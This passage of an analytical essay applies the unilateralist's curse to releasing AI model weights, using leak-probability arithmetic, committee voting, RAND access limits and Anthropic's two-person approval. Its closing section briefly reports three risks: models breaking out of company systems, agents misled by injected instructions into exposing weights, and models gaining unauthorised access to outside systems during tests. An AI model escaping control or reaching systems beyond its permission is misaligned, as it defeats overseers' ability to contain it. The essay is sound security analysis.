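Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or careless and the bidders' estimates are right on average, because the item goes to the highest bidder rather than the average one.

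The replications of GPT-2 fit the unilateralist's curse. Connor Leahy and Hugging Face held back, but the Brown students published, which made the others' restraint ineffective. The students may well have been right. The curse implies only that letting the most optimistic party decide will produce too many releases over time, not that the optimist is wrong in any particular case.

Suppose *n* people can each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a probability *p* of deciding to publish it. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of a release is therefore:

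1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p*, the chance that one person thinks publishing would do good, from how much people's estimates vary. If publishing would do one unit of net harm, and the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, *p* is about 16%. The chance of a release is then about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

### A hundred holders and a committee of seven

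If 100 people hold a model's weights and each has a 1% chance of publishing them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is also about 63% for a thousand people with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, as in the earlier example about LLaMA, because the expected number of leakers is one in both cases.

If seven people each have a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a release, and any one of them can publish, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. If at least four must agree, the chance falls to about 0.3%. There are 35 possible groups of four, but the chance that a particular four are all in favour and the other three are not is only 0.1^4 × 0.9^3, or about 0.007%, and larger majorities are even less likely.

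But if those seven people work at the company with 100 holders, the overall chance of a release is still about 63%, almost all of it from leaks.

Competitors can undermine a careful committee in the same way. If ten developers have equally dangerous models and each has such a committee, the chance that at least one officially publishes its model is 2.7%. If one of the ten instead leaves the decision to a founder with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, that chance rises to 12%.

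### How shared beliefs and pressure change the results

These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they see the same test results and talk to one another. If all 100 holders thought exactly alike, there would in effect be only one decision, and the chance of a release would be 1% instead of 63%.

In practice, a single event might affect everyone. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody at a company would leak its model, but in the tenth a scandal gives each of the 100 people who hold the weights a 10% chance of doing so. Each person's risk still averages 1% a year. The chance of at least one leak averages about 10% a year, but in the year of the scandal a leak is almost certain. The company could go several years without a leak and still know little about what its staff would do in a scandal.

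Shared beliefs make a committee less useful. If all seven members believe the same misleading test 10% of the time, they will approve a harmful release 10% of the time, instead of 0.3% if they erred independently. Members who rely on different evidence are therefore more valuable than extra members who have read the same report.

Pressure can do similar damage. If a founder who wants a release raises each of the seven members' chance of agreeing from 10% to 50%, a majority will approve it half the time. Liang might put such pressure on DeepSeek's committee.

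People outside the company can also put pressure on holders. RAND warns that spies can hide whom they work for and choose a story that suits an employee's beliefs. A spy might pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. One spy could use the same story on many employees, so their decisions would no longer be independent.

An average can also mislead when one person is much more likely to leak than the others. If 99 of the 100 holders would never leak and the last one certainly would, the average chance is still 1%, but a leak is certain.

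### What a well-meaning holder should do

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. A holder who wants to publish should ask why nobody else has done so, since the others may have noticed a danger that she missed.

They work out how much more cautious to be in a simple case where the holders can't communicate. If only one person can act, she should do so when she estimates the net benefit to be above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 times the standard deviation of their errors, and if four can, at least one standard deviation. This assumes that everyone follows the same rule and knows how many others there are, and few people could put a number on the net benefit of releasing a model.

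A simpler rule is to publish a model only if most of the people able to publish it would vote to do so. Stability AI wanted to wait, so under this rule Runway would have had to consider that before publishing Stable Diffusion 1.5. When those able to publish can talk to one another, they can hold a real vote.

Deciding who should vote is hard, though. Developers who consider a kind of model too dangerous may never build one, so a vote among those who have one would favour publication. It would also exclude nearly everyone the release might harm. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge both problems but do not resolve them.

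### Who could have acted in the main cases

The table separates people who could copy a model's weights from developers who could train a comparable model. "At least" means the true number may be much higher.

| Model | Who settled the release | Who could copy the weights | Who could replicate the model | How sure the count is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI, approver unnamed | Unknown number of staff and some research partners | More than five groups by August 2019 | Good for replication, poor for copying |
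| GPT-3 (withheld) | OpenAI, approver unnamed | Unknown | At least one company within about seven months | Fair for replication, none for copying |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway | Staff at Runway and probably Stability AI | Unknown, but anyone could train version 1.4 further | Poor |
| LLaMA | An anonymous leaker | Unknown number of Meta staff and approved applicants | Probably several large developers | Poor |
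| Llama 2 | Zuckerberg | Unknown number of Meta staff | Probably several large developers | Poor |
| WizardLM-2 | A Microsoft research team, by mistake | At least that team | Unknown, but the base model was public | Poor |
| DeepSeek R1 | Probably Liang | Unknown | At least OpenAI | Minimum only |
| gpt-oss-120b | Altman or someone he designated | Unknown | At least three developers of open models | Good minimum for replication, none for copying |
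| GLM-5.3 | Unknown | Z.ai staff, and possibly its testers | At least Anthropic | Minimum only |
| Muse Spark Open | Probably Zuckerberg | Unknown | At least Moonshot and Z.ai | Good minimum for replication, none for copying |

The replication column is the more reliable of the two counts because developers usually announce their models. None of these cases has a documented number of people who could copy the weights. The closest figure is Nevo's 2024 estimate of hundreds of people, which he didn't tie to any particular company.

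### How many employees should have access

RAND's 2024 study recommends limiting access to model weights but doesn't report how many people had it. At the second of the study's five security levels, the whole development team may have access to the weights. That level isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that stage.

The third level is meant to stop disgruntled employees as well as criminal groups. It sets three limits:

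- **100 people** may run any code they like on the weights, through a system that restricts how much data comes out.
- **50 people** may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections and in a room where nobody can bring in or remove storage devices.
- **20 people** may make copies. Each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

If 300 people can copy a model's weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is 26%. With 20 people, it would be 2%.

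Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the software that researchers use to find faults in a model, or to study how it works internally, needs full access to the weights.

Limits on outgoing data let people keep working with weights while making the weights hard to take. RAND's examples include capping a server's output at 400 kilobytes an hour and giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. With that quota, one person would need 83 years to take a one-terabyte model.

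A group of thieves could be much faster. They might settle for a rougher copy with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which would shrink the model to 250 gigabytes. Fifty researchers together could steal this copy in five months. RAND therefore advised developers to limit the number of accounts with a quota, and to assume that a thief needs much less data than the full model.

### Two-person approval at Anthropic

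According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits "preliminary".

By February 2026, Anthropic had listed further controls in a risk report. Employees with special privileges on its cloud systems had to sign in again every hour, and technical restrictions stopped anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected area. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) adds that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters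 to block all outgoing traffic by default. None of these documents gives the number of people who still had access.

Access was becoming tighter, but in the February report, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its protections were meant to stop. It defined them as those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. Two-person approval and data limits would still hinder them, but Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop them. Employees with access are best placed to publish the weights on their own.

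The value of two-person approval depends heavily on how the second person behaves. Suppose each of the 100 holders has a 1% chance of being willing to leak, and now needs a colleague's approval to get the weights:

| How the second person behaves | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| There is no second person | 63% |
| Colleagues approve 90% of leakers' requests because the stated reason sounds plausible | About 60% |
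| Willing leakers can find and approve one another | 26% |
| The system picks a colleague at random, who approves only if also willing to leak | About 1% |

The rule therefore works best when the person making the request can't choose who approves it, and when the approver checks the reason properly. A leaker who asks the wrong colleague also risks being reported. Even a careful approver can be deceived, because someone with a real need for the weights can use the same permission to copy them. A developer still needs limits on outgoing data to make such copying difficult.

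### What outsiders have checked

By May 2025 Anthropic held several certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Outside experts had also reviewed the initial design of its stronger protections and suggested important improvements. The certifications are evidence that Anthropic manages security in an organised way, but the public can't learn from them how many employees can copy a model.

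METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, so it could assess evidence that the public couldn't see. But reviewing a company's account of its precautions doesn't test whether someone could take the model's weights.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. It had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

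Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic removed details about two-person approval from its February report to protect public safety, and a list of people who can approve access would help a spy decide whom to approach. A company could still let an auditor count the accounts and publish a range, such as 20 to 50.

An auditor would also have to decide whom to count. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's definition of insiders doesn't seem to include staff at Amazon or Google, which run Anthropic's models on their own servers. Anthropic does require such partners to have equivalent security, including approval for access. But if a cloud company's technician could copy the weights, a count of only Anthropic's staff would be too low.

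Official lists can miss people for other reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They had access for about two weeks to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and used it without being on any list of approved users. The contractors had only hosted access, and nobody took any weights.

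### When too many people can say no

Requiring more people to agree means that more people could wrongly block a good release. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, because when everyone has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can block most resolutions.

Suppose seven people are considering a model that would do more good than harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it. They will block the release 52% of the time if all seven must agree, but only 0.3% of the time if four votes are enough. A majority vote protects against both wrongly blocking and wrongly releasing a model, provided that the voters judge independently.

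Some people think the greater danger is too little independent action. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access would presumably have opposed the leak, so he would not have gone ahead if he had followed a rule of deferring to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that people acting alone have usually done good.

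Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies were often too deferential, so the curse may have corrected an existing bias towards caution. The same could be true of a company whose lawyers, security staff and executives can each stop a release, though this is harder to believe if a founder has already promised the release in public.

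Model weights differ from most of these examples because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't withdraw a published one. That is a reason to accept more mistaken refusals than mistaken releases. Refusals still do some harm, since researchers and defenders go without the model in the meantime. Reconsidering each refusal after a few months would reduce that harm without giving any single person the power to publish.

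### Should AI agents be included?

AI developers increasingly use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its internal use of agents had reached a scale its traditional access controls weren't built for. It also said it had to guard against both people stealing weights and its own models breaking out of its systems.

Like an employee, an AI agent should be counted if it can access the weights and send them outside the company. An agent that only drafts documents probably can't, but one that manages storage servers might. An agent working through an engineer's account may have all of that engineer's permissions, and a company that counted only people would overlook it. The agent could publish the files by mistake or because an attacker had given it misleading instructions.

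Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so it would be wrong to count each running copy of an agent as a separate person. They are more like the 100 holders who think alike. But their tasks and instructions differ, so they also behave differently, and a very rare failure has many chances to occur. If an agent had a one-in-100,000 chance of exposing the weights each time it ran, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one exposure in 50,000 runs would be 39%.

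Agents could also weaken two-person approval. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same mistakes both times. A review by a person or a different model is more likely to be independent.

Outsiders can't yet estimate how much agents add to the risk. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists this among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. The incidents happened in outside evaluators' environments, so they don't show that a model could have reached Anthropic's weights.
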